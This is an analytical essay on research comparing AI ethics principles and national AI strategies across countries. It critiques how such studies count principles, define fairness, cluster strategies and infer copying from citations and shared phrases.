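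Fjeld and colleagues (2020), in *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, chose 36 prominent documents, few enough to compare side by side in one chart, and grouped their contents into eight broad themes. Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, used 21 documents that had been influential internationally. *Ethics Without Teeth?* gives the results of both, which differ a good deal from those of Jobin and colleagues:

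| Share of documents with the principle | Jobin and colleagues (84) | Fjeld and colleagues (36) | Hagendorff (21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 87% | 94% | 68% |
| Fairness or justice | 81% | 100% | 77% |
| Accountability or responsibility | 71% | 97% | 77% |
| Privacy | 56% | 97% | 77% |

Depending on the study, privacy appears in nearly all documents or in little more than half. This difference may arise because famous documents are more thorough than obscure ones. A broad theme is also easier to match than a narrow principle.

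Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2024) wanted a larger and more varied sample for *Worldwide AI Ethics*. They collected 200 documents from 37 countries and several international organisations, using two existing inventories and web searches. Ten researchers divided the first reading among themselves. One of them then reviewed all 200 documents to apply the same standard throughout, and the team settled on 17 principles.

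The most common principles were again transparency, fairness, privacy and accountability, now joined by reliability and safety, which appeared in 78 percent of documents. The top five were the same in Europe and North America. In Asia, accountability (70 percent) came sixth, behind beneficence and non-maleficence (74 percent). Governments most often named transparency, companies reliability, and civil-society groups fairness.

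The sample more than doubled in size, but its geographic range barely widened. The United States supplied 58 documents, while all of Latin America supplied seven. Corrêa and colleagues think other regions have their own debates about AI ethics, which a search for published guidelines in a few European languages misses.

### Recounting the same documents

These studies reviewed many of the same documents, so a later study that confirms an earlier one is only partly independent evidence. Gornet and colleagues compared the samples of earlier reviews and found that the sample of Jobin and colleagues included 18 of Hagendorff's 21 documents and 20 of those used by Fjeld and colleagues. One of the two inventories used for the review of 200 documents contained 74 of the 84 documents in the sample of Jobin and colleagues.

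Later studies have also reused earlier categories, which makes researchers likely to find the principles already on their lists. Corrêa and colleagues started with a list of principles based on past work. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), a study of what users in different cultures want from AI, still takes its list of eleven principles from Jobin and colleagues.

Gornet and colleagues tried to avoid this by analysing all the words in the documents. They began with 730 documents listed in earlier reviews or inventories and kept 436 that were in English, dealt with AI ethics and made recommendations without being legally binding. Software then cut the texts into 40-word segments and grouped those with similar vocabulary.

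The segments fell into six groups, which Gornet and colleagues reduce to three main vocabularies plus a generic remainder. The technical vocabulary covers models and their applications. The regulatory one covers law and policy, and often includes "must" and "shall". The business one covers programmes and plans for staying competitive. Some topics belong mainly to one vocabulary, as explainable AI does to the technical one. Fairness appears in all three, but Gornet and colleagues suspect that it does not always mean the same thing.

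Their results also show that the choice of search terms can determine whether fairness appears to be a majority or minority concern in the same collection. "Fair" or "fairness" appears in 72 percent of the documents. A search for "fairness", "algorithmic fairness" or "bias" finds 48 percent, and a filter based on the justice and fairness keywords of Jobin and colleagues finds only 18 percent (78 documents).

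### What "100 percent" means in the 2026 comparison

The most recent count appears to show the strongest consensus. The abstract of *Ethics Without Teeth?* reports "universal adoption" of societal well-being, fairness, accountability and privacy, and 75 percent adoption of transparency and security.

These are percentages of regions, not of declarations. The study divides the national declarations among Europe, the Americas, Africa and Asia, and counts a region as adopting a principle if more than half of its declarations name it. A score of 100 percent means all four regions adopted the principle, and 75 percent means three did. If six in ten declarations in every region named fairness, it would score 100 percent even though four in ten left it out.

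The shares of declarations are lower. Fairness appears in 75 percent of the European declarations and 88 percent of the Asian ones. Europe counts as adopting privacy even though the threshold is more than half and only 50 percent of its declarations include it. Transparency appears in every European declaration but has a lower overall score than privacy because it missed the threshold in the Americas. The score for accountability is 100 percent in the paper's abstract but 75 percent in its discussion section.

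The sample is also hard to generalise from. The study sampled declarations that were prominent in earlier comparative research, and its appendix lists 33 regional texts, although the article reports 45 national declarations. Some of the 33 are not national policy. Canada's entry is the Montréal Declaration, which a university issued, and South Korea's is the declaration of an international summit in Seoul. China's entry is the Beijing AI Principles, but MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, described a different set of principles, from the Chinese science ministry, as the most official statement of the country's approach at the time.

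One researcher did all the coding. The article argues that a second coder was unnecessary because every declaration had an explicit list of principles to copy. But the coding required judgement, because the researcher merged terms such as "do no harm", "beneficence" and "social and environmental benefits" into two categories, societal and environmental well-being. A promise to avoid harm and a promise to do good can therefore count as the same principle, which makes it easier for societal well-being to reach 100 percent.

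### Why a shared label is weak evidence

Even an accurate count of shared principles would only show that governments use the same words. Jobin and colleagues found that documents listing the same principle differed on what it means, why it matters, whom or what it applies to, and how to achieve it. Some documents recommended that developers make AI transparent by publishing source code, while others recommended disclosing a system's limitations or how much money had gone into it. Data protection authorities and non-profits tended to propose audits, while companies tended to propose technical solutions.

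The meaning of fairness varies at least as much. Corrêa and colleagues contrast an Internet Society paper, in which fairness means that AI provides opportunities for everyone, with principles from New Zealand, in which it means that AI does not unjustly harm people. An AI tutor that only rich families could afford would fail the first standard but might meet the second.

Engineers have more exact definitions of fairness. Two common ones are demographic parity, which requires a system to approve the same share of each group, and equal opportunity, which requires it to approve the same share of the qualified people in each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that sources such as the OECD AI Principles do not specify which definition to use.

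Suppose Norland's fairness rule for bank loans requires demographic parity and Sudria's requires equal opportunity. A bank has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 60 in the first group and 30 in the second would repay a loan. If the bank could identify these people perfectly, it would approve only them. This meets Sudria's rule, because everyone who would repay gets a loan, but breaks Norland's, because the approval rates are 60 and 30 percent.

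If the bank instead approves the 45 safest applicants from each group, it satisfies Norland's rule. But it breaks Sudria's, because it turns away 15 of the 60 people in the first group who would have repaid and none of the people in the second group who would have repaid. It can satisfy both rules only by making loans it knows will fail or by making no loans. Both governments could still list fairness among their AI principles, and a coder would give each of them a 1.

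A label is also weaker evidence of what a government intends if governments with other intentions would use it too. Suppose 95 percent of governments that intend to act against biased AI list fairness as a principle, and 85 percent of other governments do too. An observer who starts with even odds that a government intends to act should raise the probability to only 53 percent after seeing fairness on its list (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85)). A more demanding phrase would be better evidence. If 40 percent of governments that intend to act named a specific test for bias, and only 5 percent of the others did, seeing one would raise the probability from 50 to 89 percent.

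### Fairness in the EU, China, the United States and Kenya

The EU's 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* combine fairness with diversity and non-discrimination. Under the guidelines, AI should not treat people worse because of the group they belong to, and its benefits and burdens should be shared justly. People should also be able to contest decisions that AI makes about them.

A set of Chinese ethical norms, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, links "fairness and justice" to inclusiveness and to people's "legitimate rights and interests". *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), a comparison of several governance frameworks, concludes that China treats fairness more as equitable development and access to AI. This is a difference of emphasis, because the Beijing AI Principles also call for less discrimination and bias, and the EU's guidelines also address who benefits.

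The meaning of "bias" has changed within the United States. *Ethics Without Teeth?* says that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI aimed to "prevent discrimination and unlawful bias". President Trump revoked that order in 2025 and issued another. The study records "freedom from bias" as a principle of the new order, but there the

term used is "ideological bias", meaning political slant. A company that adjusted an image generator to show more women as engineers might be reducing bias in the first order's sense but adding it in the second's.

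The study's appendix lists "inclusivity", "non-discrimination" and the preservation of Kenyan culture for Kenya's 2025–2030 strategy, but has no separate entry for fairness. Whether Kenya agrees with the others about fairness therefore depends on how a coder groups these terms. Participants in *Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of how people in different places understand global AI principles, also emphasized inclusion. They took fairness to mean "equity in inclusion" rather than equal outcomes.

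These meanings are all plausible, and they overlap, but they would lead regulators to check different things: whether a system's decisions discriminate, whether poorer regions have access to it, whether its answers lean left or right, or whether it serves people whom foreign developers overlooked.

### Agreeing on a word first

Vague terms can still be useful, because governments that cannot agree on a definition of fairness may still agree that AI should be fair and work out the details later. Corrêa and colleagues cite Seger, who similarly argues that principles are a good starting point for regulation and help bring a country's own culture into its rules.

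Some AI principles have become law in the EU. *Ethics Without Teeth?* traces fairness, transparency and accountability from the non-binding texts of the OECD and UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, to legal duties in the AI Act. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* likewise finds that these three principles and privacy have "survived into legislation".

China and Europe may also have more common ground than their differences in wording suggest. The World Economic Forum's *Can China and Europe find common ground on AI ethics?* (2021) calls the two approaches "seemingly different, though not contradictory" and sees a basis for cooperation, although *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (Fung and Etienne, 2021) describes a widespread worry about "presumed consensualism" in AI ethics. Zhu, a researcher interviewed by the Austrian research institute IIASA, also warns against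 assuming that Chinese ideas of fairness in AI are completely different from Western ones, and notes that privacy is the most common concern in Chinese writing on AI ethics.

The EU's example is encouraging but unusual. *Ethics Without Teeth?* says the EU was able to turn principles into law because its member states agreed, methods for assessing AI systems already existed, and national authorities had the power to punish violations. No global body has comparable powers, so each government fills in the details itself, and its successor may fill them in differently, as the two American orders show.

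This matters if the resulting rules are incompatible. If Norland requires companies to register their AI systems and Sudria requires them to explain how the systems work, a company can do both, and the shared commitment to transparency has made AI more open in each country. The two fairness rules for loans are harder to reconcile, and a bank that wants to avoid bad loans would need a different lending policy in each country.

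## What comparisons of whole national strategies find

Four comparisons of whole strategies published in 2026 reached conclusions that are hard to reconcile. Faveri and Bhasin found that nearly every government makes the same few commitments. Singh and colleagues found regional groups, with the United States and China each on its own. Antoine and Chalmers, in *How countries write their AI futures*, found groups that cut across regions, with the United States alongside Brazil and Bangladesh, and China alongside India and Japan. Schoch, in *No Fate But What We Make*, compared only American, European, Chinese and international texts and found increasingly similar ideas expressed in different vocabularies.

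Much of the conflict comes from which documents each team read and what it counted.

### Near-unanimity in 74 strategies

Faveri and Bhasin read every strategy twice, once to build a codebook and once to apply it, and copied out a passage to support each code. For Spain's 2024 strategy, for example, a line about new university AI courses supported the code for training skilled workers. They do not report how often their coders agreed.

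Support for national AI research appears in 71 of the 74 strategies, ethical use of AI in 68, building national capacity in 61 and becoming an AI leader in 59. Leadership is an odd goal to share because most of the 59 cannot achieve it, though some, like Kenya, mainly want to lead their region.

Commitments that would constrain a government are less common. Fewer than 30 strategies encourage public consultation, and fewer than 30 focus on legislation and regulation. Human dignity appears in fewer than 35, as does diversity and inclusion. Human rights appear as a goal in 23 strategies and national security in 15.

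Faveri and Bhasin see a structural gap between ethical language and the commitments that would give it effect. They warn of "ethics washing", in which a government adopts the language and does little else. Such a gap probably exists, but the contrast between 68 and 23 exaggerates it. Their codebook treats ethical use as a principle, whereas the 23 strategies are those that mention human rights among their goals. Human rights as a principle has a separate code, so a government that promised to respect human rights while pursuing economic growth could count towards the 68 but not the 23. Ethical use is also a broad heading with ten narrower codes, including privacy and reliability, so a strategy can qualify in many ways. It is fairer to compare ethical use with other principles, such as dignity and inclusion, each of which appears in fewer than half of the strategies.

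Digital Action's *New Report* (2026), which covers eight countries in the Middle East and North Africa that had announced national AI strategies, supports the idea of a gap. Morocco had not published the relevant policies, and nobody could find Tunisia's strategy, although the government and the media had referred to it. The advocacy group read closely the policies of the other six (Egypt, Jordan, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates) and found ethical language that was often not backed by enforceable rights or independent oversight. Countries further along in adopting AI did no better at providing these protections.

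### Agreement through silence

These counts also give the chance that two strategies drawn at random agree about an element. If a share *p* of strategies mention it, both mention it with probability *p*² and neither does with probability (1 − *p*)². The chance of agreement is the sum:

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

| Element | Strategies (of 74) | Both mention it | Neither mentions it | Chance of agreement | Both mention it, if at least one does |
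|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for AI research | 71 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Ethical use | 68 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Building capacity | 61 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| National security | 15 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.11 |

(The formula treats the two draws as independent, which makes little difference with 74 strategies.)

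Pairs of strategies agree about national security exactly as often as they agree about becoming an AI leader, because 15 strategies mention the first and 15 omit the second. But when two strategies agree about leadership, usually both have set it as a goal, whereas 94 percent of the agreement about national security comes from pairs that both omit it. For human rights, the figure is 83 percent. The last column ignores shared omissions, and national security and human rights rank lowest there.

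Governments can also disagree about military AI when their AI strategies all leave it out, since they may deal with it in other documents. Faveri and Bhasin note that Canada's 2026 defence industrial strategy discusses AI throughout.

Whole strategies can differ even when agreement on each element is high. If the six elements in the table were independent, two randomly chosen strategies would agree on all six only about 15 percent of the time.

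### Is convergence speeding up?

Faveri and Bhasin also conclude that convergence has accelerated since 2020, and that governments still drafting their first strategy have less and less room to find their own answers. Their evidence is a set of charts showing how many strategies from each year contain each code. The years are very uneven:

| 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
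|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 18 | 9 | 11 | 5 | 6 | 12 | 5 |

On such a chart, a commitment found in every strategy would appear to drop from 18 mentions in 2019 to five in 2022. Faveri and Bhasin acknowledge this problem but decided against percentages because those would also mislead with so few strategies a year.

When a year has only a few strategies, changes in their support for explainable AI are hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose half of all governments favour explainable AI throughout the period. In a year with five strategies, the share favouring it would be 20 percent or less, or 80 percent or more, about 38 percent of the time by chance. Pooling the strategies into two groups, 35 from 2020 or earlier and 39 from later, would help, but a share near one half would still have to change by about 23 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

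The most popular commitments have almost no room to converge further. For example, only three strategies lack support for AI research. If all three dated from 2020 or earlier, the share of strategies supporting research would have risen from 91 percent in that period to 100 percent afterward, but all three would fall in the earlier period by chance about one time in ten.

National strategies can diverge as a less common commitment spreads. If a commitment spreads from a tenth of strategies to half, the chance that two strategies agree about it, by both including it or both omitting it, falls from 0.82 to 0.50. Faveri and Bhasin describe the increased frequency of explainability and reliability after 2020 as emerging convergence, but the increase alone does not show convergence.

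The strategies of different years also come largely from different countries. Jamaica and Zambia, for example, enter the sample in 2024, so a change between 2019 and 2024 may reflect which countries were publishing rather than a change in any government's position. A better test would check whether governments that have published more than once, such as Canada, are closer together in their later strategies than in their first ones. Without that test, the claim of acceleration is plausible but weakly supported. A safer conclusion is that newcomers mostly repeat the aims of countries that published earlier.

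### Two maps of national strategies

Singh and colleagues found 18 topics in documents from 53 countries, the EU and six international organisations. One topic, whose themes include digital programmes, economic affairs, trustworthiness and labour markets, is prominent in the documents of the EU and 30 countries. Nineteen of these countries are EU members, and the other 11 include the United Kingdom, Norway, India, Saudi Arabia and Uganda. Seven Latin American countries share a topic with Spain and Turkey, and Japan shares one with South Korea. Canada, China, the United States and some of the international organisations each have a topic to themselves, but the World Bank shares its topic with several developing countries.

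Singh and colleagues suggest that the leading countries may each have a topic to themselves because their strategies are unique. However, in Project Syndicate's *AI's Shadow Global Governance* (2026), Singh describes both the American and Chinese strategies as chiefly concerned with global dominance, research and development, and scientific expertise. Governments that share those concerns do not have very different aims. Their documents do use different words, as the American topic features testbeds, benchmarking and federalism, while the Chinese one features unmanned equipment and military hardware.

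A topic model also tends to bring out differences, because a commitment that every strategy contains does not help tell strategies apart. Singh and colleagues note that concerns about data, algorithms, liability, start-ups and training appear in strategies everywhere, although this is not obvious from the topics. Hand coding found some of these commitments in almost every strategy. The same documents can therefore look nearly unanimous to a coder and fall into distinct groups in a topic model.

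Antoine and Chalmers took the latest strategy of each of 56 countries from x.Machina, a platform they co-founded that maps AI governance. They scored each text by meaning rather than keywords on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. Sorting the countries by these scores produced four groups.

| Group | Countries that Antoine and Chalmers name |
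|---|---|
| Growth-oriented (Climate + Data) | Australia, Austria, Bangladesh, Belgium, Brazil, Colombia, Denmark, Ethiopia, Ireland, Italy, Moldova, Sweden, United Kingdom, United States |
| Balanced (Ethics + Regulation) | Canada, France, Germany, Malaysia, Mexico, New Zealand, Saudi Arabia, South Korea |
| Balanced (Economic + Public) | Argentina, China, Estonia, Greece, India, Japan, Lithuania, Peru, Singapore |
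| Low-salience (Ethics + Regulation) | Cyprus, Finland, Jamaica, Malawi, United Arab Emirates |

EU members appear in all four groups. Antoine and Chalmers conclude that the familiar division into American, European and Chinese models is a poor guide to what strategies emphasise. They point out that the three labels describe different kinds of things, since "American innovation" is about what AI should deliver and "European regulation" is about how to govern it.

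Twenty-nine countries appear by name in both studies, which makes 406 possible pairs. In 153 of those pairs, the two countries share a prominent topic in the topic model, and 27 percent of these pairs also belong to the same one of the four groups. Among the 253 pairs with no topic in common, the figure is also 27 percent. Knowing that two strategies are close on one map is therefore no help in guessing whether they are close on the other. (The post names only some of the 56 countries, and may favour surprising ones, so the full data might show a weak link.)

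Neither map shows a group of countries centered on China. The United States stands alone in one and, in the other, shares a group with countries as different as Denmark and Ethiopia. If the texts contained a strong American or Chinese bloc, at least one of two such different methods would probably have detected it.

### Why the maps differ

Vocabulary and translation probably explain part of the Latin American cluster. The topic that unites Latin America and Spain includes the translated word "axis". If these countries also shared broad priorities, scores based on meaning should group them together, but those scores put Brazil and Colombia in one group, Argentina and Peru in another, and Mexico in a third. The cluster may still reflect finer priorities that eight themes cannot capture.

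Spelling may also affect the topics, because software that counts words treats "labour" and "labor" as unrelated. European governments writing in English tend to use the British spelling, while machine translation often produces the American one. The labels for the EU-centred topic and the topic shared by Finland and Sweden contain "labour", while those for the Latin American topic and the Japanese and South Korean topic contain "labor". ChatGPT wrote these labels from each topic's most probable words, so the spellings probably come from the documents.

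The same team's earlier *2023 Global Artificial Intelligence Infrastructures Report* (Singh, Shehu and colleagues, 2023) ran topic models on 54 national plans and used Google Translate, among other tools, for documents in other languages. The 2026 study may also have relied on machine translation. The team's groupings can shift from one run to the next. The 2023 report found a "British influence" cluster led by the United Kingdom, but in the 2026 results the United Kingdom shares the EU's main topic, while many of the countries that share the World Bank's topic are former British colonies.

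*AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025), a comparison of Gulf strategies, took more care with translation. It used professional translators for the Arabic documents, had the results translated back as a check, and used a glossary of key terms in both languages. This is rarely practical in comparisons of 50 or more countries.

The studies also used documents of different ages. The American topic in the topic model seems to come from federal research plans, which date from 2016 and later updates. Antoine and Chalmers used the 2025 Action Plan, and note that the legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put the United States elsewhere on their map. A country's position can change considerably over time. In an older study, *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2023) rated 34 strategies as high, medium or low on six attributes. They described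 the United States as notably worried about the dangers of AI, whereas the 2025 plan belongs to the growth-oriented group. Canada scored low on all six attributes, including the one covering ethics and bias, but is now in a group that stresses ethics and regulation. Its older ratings probably reflect its first strategy, which was largely a research programme.

The number of groups also affects how similar countries look. Sorting 56 countries into four groups puts each country with 13 others on average, so the United States was almost certain to be grouped with some unlikely companions. With 18 topics, it could have one to itself. Finer classifications make most countries look unique. Six attributes with three levels each allow 729 profiles, and Denford and colleagues found only three pairs of countries that shared one: Belgium and the United Kingdom, France and Serbia, and Sweden and the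 United Arab Emirates.

Researchers often choose the number of groups partly for convenience, even though there are statistical methods for choosing it. *National AI Strategies and Preparedness in the Arab Countries* (Bendob, 2026) sorted 11 countries by how prepared they are for AI. Bendob chose three groups partly because of a score for how well separated they were, and partly so that each would have enough members for a useful policy analysis. That is a sensible reason, but it means the result doesn't show that Arab countries naturally fall into three groups.

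Theme scores, like topic mixtures, can also fail to show whether a policy supports or opposes a theme. The 2025 American plan rejects what it calls "radical climate dogma", yet it is in the same group, labelled "Climate + Data", as the strategies of Denmark and Sweden.

### The same ideas or only the same words?

Two studies reach nearly opposite conclusions about the largest powers. Schoch's dissertation, *No Fate But What We Make*, covers 37 official documents from 2016 to 2024. Their wording differs, with American and European texts emphasising risk management, Chinese texts emphasising leadership in innovation, and those of international organisations emphasising effects on society. But Schoch finds growing overlap in the underlying ideas about safety, ethical principles and the need for standards. The documents' focus also shifts over time, from optimism about innovation in 2016 and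 2017 to social effects in 2018 and 2019, and then to risk and jobs. Schoch calls the pattern "structured divergence" and thinks coordination may be easier than the different vocabularies suggest.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, find that American, European and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025 use the same words with different meanings. They measured which words occur near each other more often than chance would predict, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The word most closely tied to "safety" is "health" in the EU's texts (0.52), "robustness" in the American ones (0.38) and "stability" in the Chinese ones (0.24). They conclude that the three powers are regulating different things under the same name. The EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimise, and China as part of the infrastructure of society.

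Both results are weaker than they sound. The 37 documents come from four kinds of author over nine years, or about one per kind of author per year, so a single unusual text could create or hide a trend. Some of the growing overlap may also come from new terms that every government adopted at about the same time.

Guo and Zhang compare different kinds of document. Their European texts include the AI Act, a product-safety law in which the phrase "health, safety and fundamental rights" appears many times. That repetition would be enough to link "safety" to "health". Their American texts include President Biden's executive order on AI, which has since been revoked. The Chinese word they track, *anquan*, means both "safety" and "security", so some of the difference comes from the language rather than the policy.

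The two findings are compatible because they concern different levels of detail. An American and a Chinese document may both call for testing AI models before release, which would make them close in meaning. But the American test might check whether a model is reliable, while the Chinese test might check whether its output could cause unrest. The two governments could then probably agree on how to document a test, but not on what counts as passing it.

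### Regional strategies and the order of events

Faveri and Bhasin also compared the three regional strategies with those of the countries in each region. The African Union's strategy was the closest to its members' strategies in goals, approaches and principles, and it omitted only two national goals. They call it an effective template and suggest that African governments relied on it because many had little capacity to develop an AI policy alone.

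The African Union's AI strategy could not have been a template for national strategies published before it. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) dates its release to July 2024 and reports a count from the same year that found about 13 African countries already had strategies or draft policies. Bendob dates Egypt's first strategy to 2021, and the 2023 report by Singh and colleagues lists one for Mauritius. Kenya's strategy and Egypt's second one, both from 2025, came after the African Union's. Nigeria's and Zambia's date from 2024 and could have come before or after it, depending on the month. Of the 12 African countries for which Faveri and Bhasin could find a strategy document, at least two had therefore published one before the African Union did, and the true number is probably higher. These early national strategies could just as well have influenced the African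 Union's.

The problem is worse for the EU. The comparison text appears to be the European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of 2025. Only five of the 74 national strategies date from 2025, and two of those are Kenya's and Egypt's, so at most three EU members could have drawn on the plan. It cannot explain any similarity between it and the earlier strategies. An earlier EU text may have had more effect. The Commission published a coordinated plan in 2018, and Singh and colleagues say the EU asked every member to draft an AI policy in 2019, the year with the most strategies in the sample.

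A finding may even reverse depending on which EU text a study uses. Faveri and Bhasin report that the EU stresses diversity and inclusion while most of its members do not. Singh and colleagues reported in 2023 that many members took their language on diversity and inclusion from the EU's plan, which, given the date, must have been an earlier text than the one Faveri and Bhasin used.

The Nordic-Baltic countries' strategies resemble their regional strategy least. They share five goals and ten approaches with it, and some common ground on ethics and transparency. Faveri and Bhasin conclude that the regional strategy works more as a declaration of values than as a plan, and that regional strategies need to be specific to bring national ones together. They do not name or date the text, but it is probably the declaration that Nordic and Baltic ministers signed in May 2018, before most of the region's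 national strategies came out. If so, the national strategies resemble it least even though it had the best chance of any of the regional texts to shape its members' strategies.

A simpler explanation is that broad documents overlap more with other documents. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* lists the African Union's five core areas: the benefits of AI for development; skills and infrastructure; risk reduction; cooperation between government and industry; and international cooperation. Almost any national strategy would match several of these, whereas a short declaration has few items to match. Comparing the African Union's text with strategies from outside Africa would show how much of the similarity is specific to the continent. If Jamaica's strategy matches the text as well as Zambia's does, the similarity is not evidence that the text served as a template.

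## How to tell copying from coincidence

Zambia's AI strategy could resemble the African Union's for three reasons. One group of drafters may have copied from the other, or both may have copied from a third text, such as another country's strategy. The two groups may also have worked separately and reached similar answers because they faced similar problems, like a shortage of trained engineers. Researchers cannot use a similarity score to tell these cases apart. Faveri and Bhasin warn that researchers who ignore timing can mistake coincidence, or separate responses to the same event, for communication or coercion.

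Researchers can narrow down the explanation using citations, distinctive phrases, dates, statistical models of adoption, and drafters' testimony. They have rarely applied any of these methods to national AI strategies, so some of the best examples come from related subjects, such as AI guidance for American schools.

### Citation networks

In a citation network, each document is a node, and an arrow runs from each document to every document it cites. Suppose Sudria's strategy cites Norland's strategy and the OECD AI Principles, while Norland's cites only the Principles. The Principles then have two incoming arrows, Norland's strategy has one and Sudria's has none. The number of incoming citations is the simplest measure of a document's prominence. Other measures, such as PageRank, give more weight to citations from prominent documents.

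Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger (2026), in *Government policy documents across 185 countries largely cite Global North sources*, built a citation network from 1.2 million government documents on all subjects. They compared countries with an H-index, which is the largest number *n* such that *n* of a country's documents have each received at least *n* citations from foreign governments. The United States scored 44 and the United Kingdom 32, while 30 countries had no foreign citations at all. In African documents, 13 percent of the policy sources cited came from the citing country itself, compared with 73 percent for a group made up mostly of Western European countries.

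If AI strategies follow the same pattern, African governments will appear to borrow a lot and European ones very little. But part of that contrast could come from how the data were gathered. Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger took their documents from Overton, a database of policy texts that is more likely to include a document if others in the database already cite it. They also suspect that a disproportionate share of the African documents in Overton were written with foreign donors or other international readers in mind.

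*Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17.5 million policy documents in the Overton database and found that 89 percent had no detected reference to another policy document. Some references are missed because Overton can only detect a reference to a document that it holds. Newer documents appear to cite other policies more often, but Murat and colleagues suggest that this may be because Overton now has more documents to match their references with.

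A missing citation is poor evidence that a government wrote its strategy alone, because civil servants are under less pressure than academics to credit their sources. Citations can also be hard to find. *MAIR* (2021), an early attempt to link AI policy documents to research, had to search running text for paper titles and authors' names because the documents had no standard way of giving references. It found references to AI papers in 37 of 196 documents.

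Citation counts can also overstate influence, because governments sometimes cite a respected text without using it. The OECD's list of official documents, speeches and web pages that cite its work on AI has 15 items, none of which is a national AI strategy. A few show real borrowing. In 2023, the Council of the EU announced that the AI Act's definition of an AI system "aligns" with the OECD's approach. But a raw count gives the same weight to a European Central Bank speech that credits the OECD under a chart, announcements of projects in which the OECD took part, and a report on South Korea that the OECD itself published.

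### Borrowing without credit

No published study appears to map citations or text reuse among national AI strategies, so nobody can say how much of the wording in the 95 strategies came from other governments, or which strategies were the main sources.

The closest study, *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), collected official school guidance from 35 American states and Puerto Rico. It found 61 citations from one state to another, in 21 of the 36 documents. In eight cases, the citing state acknowledged taking something specific, as when Wisconsin described material as "borrowed from" Washington. The other 53 were footnotes, reference-list entries or suggestions for further reading. Counting every citation as borrowing would therefore have overstated acknowledged borrowing more than sevenfold.

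Being early helped a state attract citations but did not guarantee many. Oregon published its guidance in August 2023 and is among the most cited states. California followed a month later, but only four states cite it.

Memon and colleagues then compared each document with model guidance from TeachAI, a non-profit initiative. Wyoming had used TeachAI's template word for word, while West Virginia and Utah had adapted it. Utah's guidance does not cite any other state, so it would look independent in a network of citations between states. Text matching would probably link it to Wyoming's guidance, but that could also mislead, since both states could have used the template without reading each other's documents.

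The comparison found 6,239 shared ten-word phrases across all the documents. These phrases overlap, so there is less copying than the count suggests. A copied passage of 100 words contains 91 of them, so about 70 such passages would produce the whole total.

The study also offers some evidence on whether states reached similar answers independently. If each state had designed its guidance around its own schools, states with many rural residents should have been more likely to discuss rural or underserved pupils. But the states that discussed them had a lower median share of rural residents (17 percent, against 28 percent elsewhere), although this difference could easily be chance. Results for pupils learning English and pupils with disabilities were also inconclusive. Only mentions of tribal communities fitted the prediction. In the states that mentioned them, a median of 10 percent of pupils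 were Native American or Alaska Native, compared with 0.4 percent in the rest.

This is weak evidence against independent problem-solving. With only 36 documents, a moderate effect could go unnoticed, and states with very different populations all had pupils using chatbots for homework. The states also share federal laws: data privacy appears in 35 of the 36 documents, and 29 states cite the same federal law on pupils' records, so they could have arrived at the topic without reading each other's guidance. No equivalent law binds all national governments, although EU members have many laws in common.

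### Following one phrase

The first of the OECD AI Principles, adopted in May 2019, is "inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being". All three terms were already common in international documents, but the sequence as a whole is distinctive enough to trace. Suppose the full sequence appears in the strategies of Norland, Sudria and two more imaginary countries, Estmark and Westria.

| Strategy | What it contains | What the match proves |
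|---|---|---|
| Norland, March 2018 | The phrase | Norland did not take it from the published Principles. The OECD may have taken it from Norland, or both may have used an older text. |
| Sudria, November 2019 | The phrase, with no source | Sudria's drafters probably used the Principles or a text based on them. |
| Estmark, 2021 | All five OECD principles, credited to the OECD, but with "digital well-being" in place of "well-being" | Estmark's drafters knew the Principles. They might have chosen similar values anyway. |
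| Westria, 2023 | The same list, including "digital well-being", with no source | Westria probably copied Estmark, or both copied another text with the same change. |

Westria's match is the most informative because it includes a change that is not in the original. Scholars of ancient manuscripts use the same method when they trace which copy came from which through shared mistakes. Revisions can also help. The OECD updated its principles in May 2024, so a 2025 strategy that repeats wording removed in that update must depend on the older version, either directly or through another text.

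Sudria's source is harder to identify because several bodies used the same words. Gasparotti (2019), in *EU and OECD Ethics Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence*, notes that G20 leaders adopted the OECD's guidelines soon after they came out. Sudria's drafters could have found the phrase in the G20's version without reading the OECD's.

For a real example, Norway's strategy of January 2020 includes the principles "transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability", as quoted in *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies* (Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler, 2026). These are the names of the last three OECD principles, in the same order. A drafter working independently who chose the same terms and grouped them in the same way could still have arranged them in 72 ways (two orders for the first pair, six for the next three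 words and six for the three principles). Some orders are more natural than others, so the odds against coincidence are lower than 71 to 1, but copying is still much more likely.

The wording also helps to identify the source. The EU had published its own ethics guidelines in April 2019, and Gasparotti found no major difference between them and the OECD's, so a researcher who coded only the ideas could not have told which one Norway followed. But Norway's wording matches the OECD's "robustness, security and safety" rather than the EU's "technical robustness and safety".

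The match does not show that the OECD changed Norway's policy. Norway is an OECD member, so its government had already approved the Principles when it published the strategy. The English wording may also come partly from a translator who recognised the list and used its official English terms. A researcher would also have to read the surrounding pages to tell whether the government was stating its own principles or summarising someone else's.

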